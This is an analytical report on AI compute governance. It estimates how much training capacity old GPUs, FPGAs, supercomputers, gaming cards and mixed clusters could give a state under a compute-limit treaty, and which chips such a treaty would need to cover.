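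Number formats cause a third difficulty. Brainwave's 8-bit numbers kept only 2 or 3 bits for the fraction, so neighboring values are often 10% or more apart. Chung and colleagues found that this reduced the accuracy of their finished models only slightly. But a training step may change a parameter by a hundredth of a percent, and rounding would erase the change. The H100 can train with FP8 formats that also keep only 2 or 3 bits for the fraction, but programs that do this store more precise copies of the parameters and use longer numbers for the sensitive steps. An FPGA designer would have to provide circuits for those steps too.

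The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) gives similar reasons why full training on FPGAs is rare, and adds that training methods change too fast for hardware designers to keep up. Most researchers who put language models on FPGAs only try to run them rather than train them. *Recent Developments in Transformer Inference Deployment on FPGA Platforms* (Blankestijn, Odyurt and Yousefzadeh, 2026) reviews work on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, and covers only models that are already trained.

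### Training experiments

Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) seem to have been the first to train a complete transformer on an FPGA, in *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization*. Their models had between 9 and 23 million parameters and learned to interpret requests from people booking flights. A 100-billion-parameter model is over 4,000 times larger than the largest of them.

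Even these models were too big for the memory on an Alveo U50 FPGA, so the team replaced each large matrix with a chain of small ones. A matrix of 768 by 768 numbers has about 590,000 entries, while the six small pieces that replaced it have 4,896 in total. This shrank the largest model from 93.5 megabytes to 1.8 with almost no loss of accuracy. It is unknown whether a large language model could be compressed this way without losing much accuracy.

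The FPGA used as little as a quarter of the energy of an RTX 3090 gaming card, but only when the GPU also trained the compressed model, which GPUs do badly. The energy gap was much smaller when the GPU trained the uncompressed model in the ordinary way. For the largest model, the GPU then took 108 seconds and 16.4 kilojoules to go through the data once, while the FPGA took 482 seconds and 13.0 kilojoules. The FPGA therefore used about a fifth less energy but took 4.5 times as long. The GPU also had to process one sentence at a time, which leaves most of its circuits idle.

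*LocalTrain* (2026) trained a small image-recognition network on a KV260, a low-power FPGA board. It used only whole numbers and let parts of the network learn from their own errors, which avoids a full backward pass. The network reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, after 78 minutes. The board drew 4.2 watts and used 40% less energy than a Jetson, Nvidia's small GPU computer, but took almost twice as long.

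The board sustained about 62 billion useful operations per second, or 30% of its peak. The training run took about 3e14 operations, which an H100 at 40% utilization could do in less than a second. The reference run would need about 250 million of these boards. An H100 also does almost 40 times as much useful work per watt as the board, so the board's energy savings over a Jetson are little evidence about large-scale training.

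*FPDeep* (2019) divided the training of AlexNet and VGG, two image networks with roughly 60 to 140 million parameters, among many FPGAs arranged in a line. The design could run on Catapult hardware, and its speed grew in proportion to the number of chips up to 83. Beyond that, the links between the FPGAs were too slow. Training a language model would involve far more parameters and probably thousands of FPGAs.

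### Reconfigurable chips sold for AI

Some chips combine an FPGA with rows of small fixed processors for matrix arithmetic, which AMD calls AI engines. AMD's Alveo V70 card used such a chip. AMD rated the card at 202 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly above an RTX 4090. The rating probably includes the speedup from skipping zeros. If so, the card would train at only half the rated speed, or about 0.1 H100e, and the reference run would take around 390,000 cards. AMD sold the V70 for running trained models and has since discontinued it.

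Coarse-grained reconfigurable arrays differ more from FPGAs. Their owners configure the connections between ready-made arithmetic units and memories, so the chips lose much less speed than those built from single logic blocks. The American company SambaNova sells such chips as AI processors, and they can train large models. SambaNova rates its SN40L, from 2023, at 638 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, or 0.64 H100e, so about 62,000 of them would match the reference run. The company had already used earlier chips to further train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, into a chatbot. It doesn't publish sales figures. A treaty that exempted all reconfigurable chips would also exempt processors like these.

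### How many FPGAs the world makes

There appears to be no public count of FPGAs by size, but revenue sets a rough limit. AMD and Altera are the two largest makers. AMD's Embedded division, which includes its FPGAs, had sales of $950 million in the last quarter of 2025, or $3.8 billion at a yearly rate. That figure overstates its FPGA sales, because the division also sells ordinary processors and custom chips (AMD 2025). Altera's revenue was $816 million in the first half of 2025, or about $1.6 billion a year, according to CRN's *Altera CEO Sees ‘Huge Opportunity’ To ‘Grab Share’ From AMD*. Together they sell at most $5.4 billion worth of FPGAs a year. TechTime's *Altera’s Growth Signals a Recovery in the FPGA Market* reports that sales in AMD's division grew 6% in early 2026, which is too little to change this estimate much.

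AMD's *Data Center Accelerator Cards* lists FPGA cards at $2,965 to $9,495. At the top price, the $5.4 billion would buy about 570,000 cards. If each were as fast as the largest Agilex chip, together they would equal 22,000 H100e, and the reference run would use almost two years of the two companies' combined output. Large buyers surely pay less than the list price, but even at half price the run would use about 90% of a year's output.

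The true share must be higher, because much of the revenue comes from smaller chips for phone networks, factories, cars and aircraft. If a quarter comes from the largest chips, which is only a guess, a year's output is about 5,500 H100e at list prices, and the run would need seven years' output. Older stock adds less per dollar of sales because the chips were slower. Ten years of sales at that rate would amount to 55,000 H100e if every chip had been as fast as today's best, but the Stratix V in Microsoft's first production servers had only a twenty-seventh of that speed at 16 bits.

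Buying the 1.04 million Agilex-class cards at list price would cost a state $9.9 billion, more than the $8.75 billion at which Intel valued all of Altera in April 2025. If each card drew 125 watts, as Chung and colleagues measured for a fully loaded Stratix 10, the cards would need 130 megawatts, almost five times as much as the equivalent H100s. A run of 1e24 FLOP, the strictest treaty limit, would take only 2,100 cards for a year and cost about $20 million, but the state would have to design and debug a training system that nobody has built at that scale.

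## What is lost when old and mixed hardware is trained together

Many of the stocks described so far are too small on their own for the reference run. A state might want to train one model on several kinds of hardware, such as V100s, A100s and whatever H100s it could get. The combined speed would fall short of the sum of the chips' peak speeds, because the chips have to work in step and differ in memory, links, number formats and software. Much of the research on these losses comes from China, where laboratories often have chips from several makers but too few from any one of them.

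### Waiting for the slowest chip

In ordinary training, no chip can start a new step until all the others have finished the last one, because the new step uses parameters that all of them have helped to correct. If every chip gets the same amount of work, then

speed of the pool = number of chips × speed of the slowest chip.

If each chip gets work in proportion to its speed, they all finish together and

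speed of the pool = sum of the speeds of all the chips.

Even identical chips rarely finish their work at the same time. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each using at least 128 GPUs of a single type. They simulated how long each job would have taken if no chip had fallen behind. 42.5% of the jobs ran at least 10% slower than their simulated versions, and the worst wasted 45% of their computing power. Common causes were that some chips had more layers or longer texts to process than others, and that programs paused to clear memory. Faulty hardware caused little of the delay.

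Mixing chips of different speeds also slows training if the work is divided evenly. *HETHUB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combined 128 AMD GPUs with 640 chips from an unnamed maker. When each type was used alone to train a model with 70 billion parameters, each AMD GPU did 94 trillion useful FLOP/s and each of the other chips did 48 trillion. With the two types combined, a training step took 507 milliseconds when the layers were divided evenly and 412 milliseconds when the faster chips got more layers.

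The mixed cluster reached 92% of the two groups' combined speed. Because the AMD chips made up only a sixth of the cluster, the 8% loss meant that they added only 71% of their standalone speed to that of the 640 slower chips. The paper's abstract reports 97.5%, but according to its results section, that figure is for a different combination of chips.

### Memory and links

Giving faster chips more of a model's layers works only if they have enough memory to hold those layers. Huawei's Ascend 910B2 is about 1.2 times as fast as the 910B3, but both have 64 gigabytes of memory. *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier programs that divide layers between these chips. On a 175-billion-parameter model, the slowest chip took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest, which left up to 32% of the computing power idle. Without the memory limit, the slowest chip would have taken at most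 1.13 times as long.

The programs Yu and colleagues tested included HexiScale. *HexiScale* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had reported that mixed GPUs performed about as well as identical ones with the same total peak speed. Both results may be right, because the models in that paper had 7 to 30 billion parameters and the imbalance that Yu and colleagues measured grew with model size.

Yu and colleagues got around the memory limit by giving fast chips more text instead of more layers. A chip processes its text in small pieces, so extra pieces take time but hardly any extra memory. Text can also be divided more finely than layers. If a model has 40 layers in eight stages, moving a single layer changes a stage's work by 20%. In a test with a 13-billion-parameter model, dividing the text kept the ratio between the slowest and fastest chips below 1.2, even when memory and speed were badly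 mismatched. Their program trained up to twice as fast as the earlier ones.

Too little memory can also severely slow a fast chip, even when every chip in the cluster is the same type. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested four unnamed types of chip by training a 100-billion-parameter model on 256 chips of one type at a time.

| Chip | 16-bit peak relative to an A100 | Memory (gigabytes) | Tokens per second per chip | Useful speed (trillion FLOP/s) |
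|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5–1 | 96 | 137 | 82 |
| B | 0.5–1 | 64 | 144 | 86 |
| C | below 0.5 | 32 | 46 | 28 |
| D | 1.5–2 | 32 | 99.5 | 60 |

Chip D has the highest peak speed, but it reached only 10 to 13% of that peak in training and was slower than A and B. To fit the model, the team had to keep some of D's data in the servers' main memory and split each layer over eight chips, both of which slowed training. Chip B had to discard intermediate results and recalculate them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations to the usual 6 per parameter and token, or a third more arithmetic. When a chip has too little memory, software can only choose the workaround that slows training least.

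Links between different chips are often slow too, so engineers try to send little data over them. Most of the mixed systems do this by giving each type of chip its own pipeline stages. In Tang and colleagues' model, 8,192 16-bit numbers, or 16 kilobytes, cross a boundary in each direction for each token. A cluster of 384 A chips and 1,024 B chips would process about 200,000 tokens per second if their separate speeds simply added up. At that rate, only 3.3 gigabytes per second would cross each boundary in each direction for the entire cluster.

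Slow links still lengthen training. When the data between stages went through the servers' CPUs and an ordinary network protocol instead of directly from chip to chip, each step on that cluster took 10% longer. The slowdown can be much greater if all the chips must exchange data at once. *Zorse* (2025) describes a cluster in which links within a server were over 35 times faster than links between servers. By keeping the heaviest traffic inside each server, the Zorse software trained 1.5 to 4 times as fast as other systems for mixed GPUs. The owner can increase bandwidth only by buying a better network, and even that does not speed up the links built into the chips.

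### Number formats, rounding and software

Avoiding the risks of FP16 on a V100 means using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which runs at 15.7 trillion FLOP/s, an eighth of the chip's 16-bit speed. The V100 also lacks circuits for BF16 and FP8, and software cannot add them. An H100 has eight times the V100's peak speed when it trains in a 16-bit format and 16 times when it trains in FP8. If each type of chip in a mixed run uses its own format, the program must also convert the numbers that pass between stages, and a BF16 number above 65,504 is too large for FP16.

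Chips can produce slightly different results even in the same number format, because they add up the products of a matrix multiplication in different orders and so make different rounding errors. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chips and compared its prediction error with that of the same model on A100s. The average difference was between 0.4% and 1.2%, within the 1.5% limit they had set. Yu and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps on mixed Ascends and found differences of only about 0.1%. Rounding errors therefore seem manageable, though a full training run can take hundreds of thousands of steps.

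Incompatible software from different makers is a bigger practical obstacle. According to *MindVL* (2025), the usual CUDA-based training programs cannot run directly on Huawei's Ascend chips, and simple conversions are costly and slow. The makers' communication libraries are also incompatible. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026), Hu, Jia and colleagues connected eight Nvidia H200s to eight AMD MI325Xs. The two libraries have similar commands, but training frequently froze until the team had done a lot of debugging.

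Most of this loss occurs only once. Both Tang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues have published much of their code, and planning a mixed run has become much faster. For one 13-billion-parameter model, an earlier program took more than two hours to plan how to divide the work, while Yu and colleagues' program took three and a half minutes.

### How close mixed clusters come to the sum of their parts

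The best mixed clusters have lost very little speed, although the conditions were often favorable.

| Experiment | Chips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 128 AMD, 640 unnamed | 92% of the groups' combined speed |
| Tang and colleagues | 256 each of A, B and C | 109%, or 90% with an unchanged batch |
| Tang and colleagues | 256 each of A, B, C and D | 104%, or 77% with an unchanged batch |
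| Hu and colleagues | 8 H200, 8 MI325X | over 98% |

In two of Tang and colleagues' tests, the mixed cluster was faster than its parts. Early pipeline stages store more intermediate results than late ones, so the team put the chips with the most memory first. Chips with less memory then had less to store and could skip some of the recalculation they needed when training without the other chips.

However, the figures above 100% depend on larger batches of 6 or 8 million tokens per step. At 2 million, the clusters reached only 90% and 77% of the combined speed. A state could not keep enlarging the batch as it added chips, for the same reason as on Frontier, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to a very large pool.

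Even with the larger batch, the four-type cluster's 1,024 chips did only as much useful work as about 170 H100s at 40% utilization. At that rate, the cluster would take five and a half months to reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 1e24 FLOP.

Hu and colleagues' result is the least informative about old hardware, because their two chips were almost equally fast. *HeterMoE* (2025) comes closer to the case of a state with aging V100s, though it used only four GPUs. The V100 was about as fast as the newer A40 at running the experts in a mixture-of-experts model but much slower at attention. *HeterMoE* therefore assigned most of the attention work to two A40s and the experts to two V100s. This mixed system was 95% as fast as four A40s. Four V100s reached 84% of the mixed system's speed on texts of about 4,000 tokens, but only 52% on texts of about 32,000.

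### Failures and groups that run at their own pace

A pool of old chips would also have more failures, if only because it needs more chips. If V100s failed as often as the GPUs in Titan, the 317,000 needed for the reference run would have 300 failures a day. At the rate Meta measured, 40,000 H100s would have 12 a day. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from age, because Titan and Meta's cluster also differed in design and cooling. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied a cluster with A40s, A100s and H100s for two and a half years and estimated that larger systems would need 5 to 20% more machines to cover failures.

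*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulates the time lost to chip failures in much larger clusters. The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year and the system can reorganize itself within tens of seconds. With 150,000 chips, which would have slightly more failures than the V100 pool, a run that stops completely at each failure loses 28% of its time. If the run can continue on the remaining chips, it loses 12%. The loss falls to 2% if the chips form eight groups that train independently most of the time.

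This last arrangement is Decoupled DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind that also allows different chips in one run. Each group has a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own text. A central program running on CPUs collects the groups' parameters, combines them and sends the result back, one twenty-fourth of the model at each step. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. The program can proceed as soon as one group has sent its parameters, but it waits briefly for others if this does not delay training.

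The team tried the method on eight groups of Google's TPUs, four from one generation and four from another. The chips are listed as v5e and v5p in the paper's text but as v6e and v5p in a table. The slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation.

| How the central program waits | Useful time | Average score, text tests | Average score, image tests |
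|---|---|---|---|
| For all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| For one group only | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| For one group, then briefly for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Going ahead with a single group removed the idle time but produced a much worse model. The brief wait restored the model's quality without making any group stop.

It is doubtful whether this would work as well with V100s and H100s, because an H100 is eight times as fast as a V100. The owner could put eight times as many chips into each V100 group, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. The model in the mixed-TPU test had only two billion parameters and took about 3e20 FLOP to train. The largest run in the paper took about 3e22 FLOP, or 1/17,000 of the reference run.

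### A pool of V100s, A100s and H100s

Suppose a state has 10,000 chips of each type. If all of them get the same amount of work, every chip runs at the pace of a V100, and the pool's capacity is

30,000 × 0.126 ≈ 3,800 H100e.

The H100s alone would be more than twice as fast, so adding the old chips in this way would slow the run down. If the shares match the speeds, the capacity is

10,000 × (0.126 + 0.315 + 1) ≈ 14,400 H100e.

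The H100s then do 69% of the work, the A100s 22% and the V100s 9%. The next table applies two of the losses that Tang and colleagues measured. Slow links made steps 10% longer, and a system with four types of chip ran at 77% of the chips' combined speed. The 77% figure includes idle time and other losses as well as communication. The baseline is the H100s alone, with neither loss applied.

| | No loss (H100e) | Steps 10% longer | 77% of combined speed |
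|---|---|---|---|
| H100s alone | 10,000 | | |
| All chips, equal shares | 3,800 | 3,400 | 2,900 |
| All chips, matched shares | 14,400 | 13,100 | 11,100 |

With matched shares and slow links, the pool could do about a third of the reference run in a year, while the H100s alone could do a quarter. When the pool keeps 77% of its combined throughput, the 20,000 old chips add only 11% to the H100s' output. If the pool lost more than 31%, the old chips would add nothing, and the state would do better to give them separate work, such as generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning.

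Software can avoid by far the largest loss in this example by matching each chip's share of the work to its speed instead of giving every chip an equal share. It can also overlap some of the communication with calculation. But at the assumed 40% utilization, this hardware can provide at most 14,400 H100e. The older chips also use a lot of electricity for the speed they add. A V100 draws 300 watts and an A100 draws 400, together as much as an H100, so adding them doubles the chips' electricity use for at most 44% more speed.

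### Energy per useful operation

A chip's energy per useful FLOP is its power divided by its useful speed. The table gives this in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), using the best-supported utilization for each kind of hardware. The last column shows the energy at 100% utilization, which no training run achieves. Better software can bring a chip closer to that figure, but going below it at the same precision and power requires different hardware.

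| Hardware | Utilization | Picojoules per useful FLOP | Power for the reference run (megawatts) | Picojoules at 100% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 40% | 1.8 | 28 | 0.7 |
| El Capitan | 32% | 2.1 | 34 | 0.7 |
| A100 | 40% | 3.2 | 51 | 1.3 |
| V100 | 40% | 6.0 | 95 | 2.4 |
| V100, as for GPT-3 | 20% | 12 | 190 | 2.4 |
| RTX 4090 | 40% | 6.8 | 108 | 2.7 |
| Agilex 7 FPGA | 40% | 8.2 | 130 | 3.3 |
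| LineShine | 24% | 16 | 255 | 3.9 |
| 56-core Xeon with AMX | 17% | 18 | 280 | 3.0 |
| Former Ethereum cards | 20% | 30 | 470 | 5.9 |
| Fugaku | 10% | 140 | 2,200 | 14 |

The rows for El Capitan, LineShine and Fugaku cover whole machines, while the others count only the chips and leave out servers, networks and cooling, which add a lot. Nvidia's server with eight H100s, for example, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, of which the GPUs account for 5.6. At that ratio, an H100 cluster for the reference run would need about 51 megawatts before cooling, and a V100 cluster at 40% utilization would need perhaps 170.

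An A100 would have to reach 72% utilization to match the energy per operation of an H100 at 40%. V100s and RTX 4090s could not match it even at 100%. Better software would help the Xeon most, because its useful speed is so far below its peak. At 40% utilization, it would use 7.6 picojoules per operation, not much more than a gaming card.

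## How much compute lies outside frontier accelerators

Estimating the total training compute that old hardware could supply requires knowing how much of that hardware exists, as well as what fraction of its speed is lost in training. Nobody keeps a current count of all the world's computers. The best-known count stops at 2007, and most later ones cover only AI chips.

### Counting the world's computers

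*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimates that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, that equals about 6,500 H100s, fewer than the Alps supercomputer has today.

They also found that capacity grew 58% a year. At that rate it would have reached the equivalent of 38 million H100s by 2026, but this figure means little because instructions now differ too much in how much work they do. A single instruction on an Intel matrix unit performs 16,384 operations. The 2007 total also assumes that every computer runs at full speed, because *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World’s Technological Capacity* (López and Hilbert, 2012) counts installed capacity rather than use. Hilbert's later updates cover storage and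 telecommunications but not computing.

Epoch AI's count of AI accelerators sold had passed 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Probably only 12 to 16 million of those were running, because chips take three to six months to install.

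The November 2026 update gives a growth rate but no new total. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the 8-bit capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold, and a Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as mid-2025 to mid-2026. The May article implies about 12 million H100e for mid-2025, so the total a year later was around 31 million. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, buyers added about 10 million H100e in the third quarter, bringing the total to about 40 million by the end of September.

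On the five-year assumption, the surviving V100s and A100s are only about 1% of the mid-2026 total. Epoch AI covers just five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and does not subtract broken or retired chips, and most of its estimates have a range of about a factor of two. Its count also includes some of the hardware discussed here, such as A100s sold since 2022. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) lists El Capitan's 44,500 MI300As among AMD's sales, so adding every supercomputer to Epoch AI's total would count some chips twice.

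Peak speed may also overstate how useful old chips are for running finished models. Epoch AI has an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works through long tasks. According to the Russian summary, Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, a much bigger lead than in peak 8-bit speed. The index is rough, since the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput in a test with one large model. But it suggests old accelerators would be less useful than their H100e implies for generating practice attempts in reinforcement learning, at least when the attempts are long.

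Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. China has much less, but its government, unlike most, publishes a national total.

### China's 1,882 exaflop/s

China's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 exaflop/s by the end of March 2026, according to a vice minister quoted in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), reprinted from the South China Morning Post, put this at more than 6,000 times the country's computing power in the TOP500. It said some experts suspected a "dark pool" of compute.

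The ratio compares figures measured at different precisions. The official figure is for 16-bit operations (CGTN, 2026), while the TOP500 measures 64-bit speed. The Star acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable and estimates that the official total would be 120 to 230 exaflop/s by the TOP500 standard, which is still roughly 400 to 700 times China's listed capacity.

Most of the remaining gap comes from comparing different kinds of machine. The official total covers the country's AI computing in general, but few owners of AI data centers submit results to the TOP500. The same comparison would show a "dark pool" in the United States too. Seventy percent of 31 million H100e is over 21,000 exaflop/s at 16 bits, more than 5,000 times the combined TOP500 score of El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora.

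The claim became more confused as it spread. *The Dark Pool* (2026), from the newsletter China AI Dispatch, first says the official figure is six times the TOP500's worldwide total and later says it is 6,000 times the TOP500 benchmark.

Converting the official figure to H100e makes it much less surprising:

1,882 × 10¹⁸ / (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 million H100e.

This is close to earlier outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts 460,000 H100e of legally imported chips, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 904,000 of Chinese-made chips, or 1.8 million in all.

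| Source | Date | H100e inside China |
|---|---|---|
| Government | end of 2025 | 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI (implied) | end of 2025 | about 2 million |
| ChinaTalk | end of 2025 | 1.8 million |
| Government | March 2026 | 1.9 million |
| Government | July 2026 | 2.5 million |

The government figure for 2025 comes from an official speech that a reader cited in a comment on ChinaTalk's article. The July figure is less certain. It comes from *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* on 0dev, an obscure website.

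The estimates agree more closely than their uncertainties would suggest. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggled chips alone runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. ChinaTalk also took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI, so the two estimates are not independent. The government doesn't seem to have explained whether its total uses dense speeds. If it includes the speedup from skipping zeros, the real figure could be half as large. Even so, the official total gives no reason to suspect a vast stock of computers that outsiders had missed.

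ChinaTalk's headline estimate is higher, at 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), because it includes about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk considers the rented chips unsuitable for large training runs because of the delay in communicating with China. A reader objected that this delay shouldn't prevent training, which seems right if the whole run stays inside one foreign data center.

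Nearly all of this capacity is in AI accelerators, many of them recent. The smuggled chips alone could do 16 reference runs a year, about twice as many as all the world's surviving V100s and A100s could do on the five-year assumption. Customs and sales records may not show who has the smuggled chips, so a state that could get them would have little need for old ones.

### Adding up the other hardware

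The next table combines the estimates for hardware other than current accelerators, first for the world's stock and then for what one large state might gather. The state is modeled on China, whose stock is the best documented.

The usable share excludes hardware unsuitable for training and discounts machines that run below 40% utilization, so one that reaches 20% in training counts at half its peak. The state's share is a rough assumption about how much it could take over or buy, whether or not anyone would notice.

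| Hardware | Units worldwide | Peak H100e | Usable share of peak | Share one state could command | H100e after losses, one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100s and A100s | 0.3–2.5 million | 90,000–640,000 | 90–100% | 5–10% | 4,500–59,000 |
| Scientific supercomputers | 14 large machines | 210,000–240,000 | 50–90% | 2–20% | 2,000–43,000 |
| All gaming cards | 150–200 million | 7–9 million | small | | |
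| RTX 4090s and 5090s only | 1.5–2 million | 250,000–420,000 | 65–100% | 5–15% | 8,000–63,000 |
| Former Ethereum cards only | 6–14 million | 150,000–350,000 | 50% | 1–5% | 750–9,000 |
| Server CPUs with matrix units | 16–24 million | 0.9–1.4 million | 44% | 1–5% | 4,000–31,000 |
| FPGAs | unknown | up to 55,000 | untested | up to 5% | up to 2,800 |

The state's shares come from the following reasoning:

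- **V100s and A100s:** ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 A100s and 121,000 A800s, roughly a fifth of the world's supply. The government might take a quarter to half of those that survive.
- **Supercomputers:** China also has about a fifth of the listed capacity. The low figure assumes that the government diverts a tenth of its machines, and the high figure all of them.
- **Gaming and mining cards:** A state could buy 75,000 to 300,000 of the fastest gaming cards over several years. Former mining cards are harder to collect because they have scattered among many owners.
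- **CPUs:** The world total assumes two to three years of sales at the rate estimated earlier, with 28 cores per CPU. The state's share would be 160,000 to 1.2 million CPUs, mostly from cloud companies.

Gaming cards have most of the peak capacity, but hardly any of it is practical for a large run because the average card is slow and has little memory. If the slower cards are excluded, apart from those once used to mine Ethereum, all this hardware would amount to 0.8 to 2 million H100e after losses. That is enough for 20 to 50 reference runs a year, but is only 3 to 6% of the mid-2026 stock of AI accelerators.

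For the single state, the last column adds up to between 19,000 and 208,000 H100e. If the state trained one model on all of this hardware and the pool kept 77 to 90% of its combined speed, the range would be 15,000 to 190,000 H100e. Both ends are unlikely, because every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction. Using the geometric mean of each range and the lower pooling efficiency of 77% gives about 50,000 H100e, slightly more than the reference run needs.

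That estimate should carry little weight, because it depends more on how much compute the state could command than on any technical figure, and because nobody has trained a large model on such a mixture of hardware. It also leaves out Huawei's Ascend 910Bs, which total 194,000 H100e, more than the whole pool even under the most favorable assumptions.

The result would differ for another country. The United States could draw on El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and Lux, which together have at least 100,000 H100e at peak, two and a half times what the reference run needs at 40% utilization. A small state without large supercomputers or cloud companies would depend mostly on what it could buy.

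### Which hardware could reach each limit

The four thresholds are the reference run, the proposed limits of 1e24 and 1e25 FLOP, and a smaller run of 1e23 FLOP, which 8 H100e could complete in a year. The table shows how long the state would need to reach each one using a single kind of hardware.

| Hardware | 1e23 FLOP | 1e24 FLOP | 1e25 FLOP | Reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100s and A100s | under a day | 0.5–6 days | 5–65 days | 0.7–9 years |
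| Scientific supercomputers | up to 1.5 days | 0.7–15 days | 7–150 days | 0.9–20 years |
| RTX 4090s and 5090s | under a day | 0.5–4 days | 5–37 days | 0.6–5 years |
| Former Ethereum cards | up to 4 days | 3–39 days | 32–390 days | 4–53 years |
| Server CPUs with matrix units | under a day | 1–7 days | 9–73 days | 1.3–10 years |
| FPGAs | at least 1 day | at least 10 days | at least 100 days | at least 14 years |

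The state could complete the reference run on A100s, supercomputers or fast gaming cards only if the compute available from that source were close to the highest estimate. Former mining cards, CPUs and FPGAs would take more than a year even at their highest estimates. The supercomputer figure is especially optimistic because it assumes that several machines at different sites could work on one model without further losses.

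The 1e25 limit is much easier to reach. Even on the lowest estimate, every kind of hardware would pass it within five months, except former mining cards, which would need just over a year, and FPGAs, which are untested.

A training run of 1e24 FLOP would need only a small share of the hardware the state could command. Spread over a year, it would take 80 H100e, which is less than 2% of the lowest estimate for A100s and V100s and 4% of the lowest estimate for supercomputers. A run of 1e23 FLOP would need a tenth of that, or 8 H100e. At these sizes, the world's total stock matters little, because a single university, company or government laboratory may own enough hardware.

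### Frontier growth and better algorithms

Outside hardware is becoming less important as frontier training runs grow. If the largest run a year from now were five times as large as the reference run, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of past growth, it would need 200,000 H100e, more than the state could pool even under the most favorable assumptions.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest data center in August 2024 had 80,000 H100e, twice what the reference run needs, and that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since. At that rate, the largest site would now have over a million H100e. A state limited to old hardware would fall further behind each year unless a treaty stopped the frontier from growing.

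Better algorithms matter if a treaty is trying to prevent a state from reaching a given capability, because they reduce the number of FLOPs it needs. They don't help it reach a fixed number of FLOPs sooner. The next table assumes that the number of FLOPs needed to match the capability of the reference run falls by a factor of three every year, the estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart. It shows which hardware would be enough even on the lowest estimate, if the state keeps all its hardware working.

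| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100e for one year | Hardware that becomes sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5e26 | 40,000 | none |
| 1 | 1.7e26 | 13,000 | none |
| 2 | 5.6e25 | 4,400 | fast gaming cards, V100s and A100s |
| 3 | 1.9e25 | 1,500 | supercomputers, server CPUs |
| 4 | 6.2e24 | 490 | former Ethereum cards |

1e23 FLOP is worth including because, by the same calculation, after about two years of such progress a run of that size would match today's 1e24 FLOP run.

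A constant factor of three is a strong assumption. Developers test new methods on large numbers of chips, so a treaty that restricted their compute might slow the discovery of better algorithms. Some improvements also depend on newer hardware. A method that relies on FP8 arithmetic gives little benefit on a V100, and a mixture-of-experts model that trains efficiently over fast links might not do so on gaming cards. A state using old hardware would probably benefit less from algorithmic progress than the table suggests.

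Old chips also wear out. If A100s last five years on average, very few will still work in 2030, but newer chips will be old by then. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has recently begun shipping its Rubin chips, so the H100 is now two generations old. Nvidia sold about four million chips of the H100 generation outside China, enough for around 100 reference runs a year. Even if half of them had failed by 2030, the rest would have several times the capacity of today's surviving V100s and A100s.

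## Which chips a treaty would have to cover

V100s, gaming cards and server CPUs can all train a model, but a state would have to declare them only if the treaty's definition of a covered chip included them. A narrow definition would leave out much of the hardware described so far, while a broad one would also cover machines in company server rooms and internet cafés. Drafters can choose among several tests for which chips to cover, and the United States has already tried most of them in its controls on chip exports to China.

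### Possible tests

Peak speed is the easiest thing to check because manufacturers publish it. A speed threshold can cover A100s and everything newer, but it misses machines built from many slow processors. Eighteen of OceanLight's processors are needed to match one H100, yet the whole machine could pass the 1e24 FLOP limit in 12 days.

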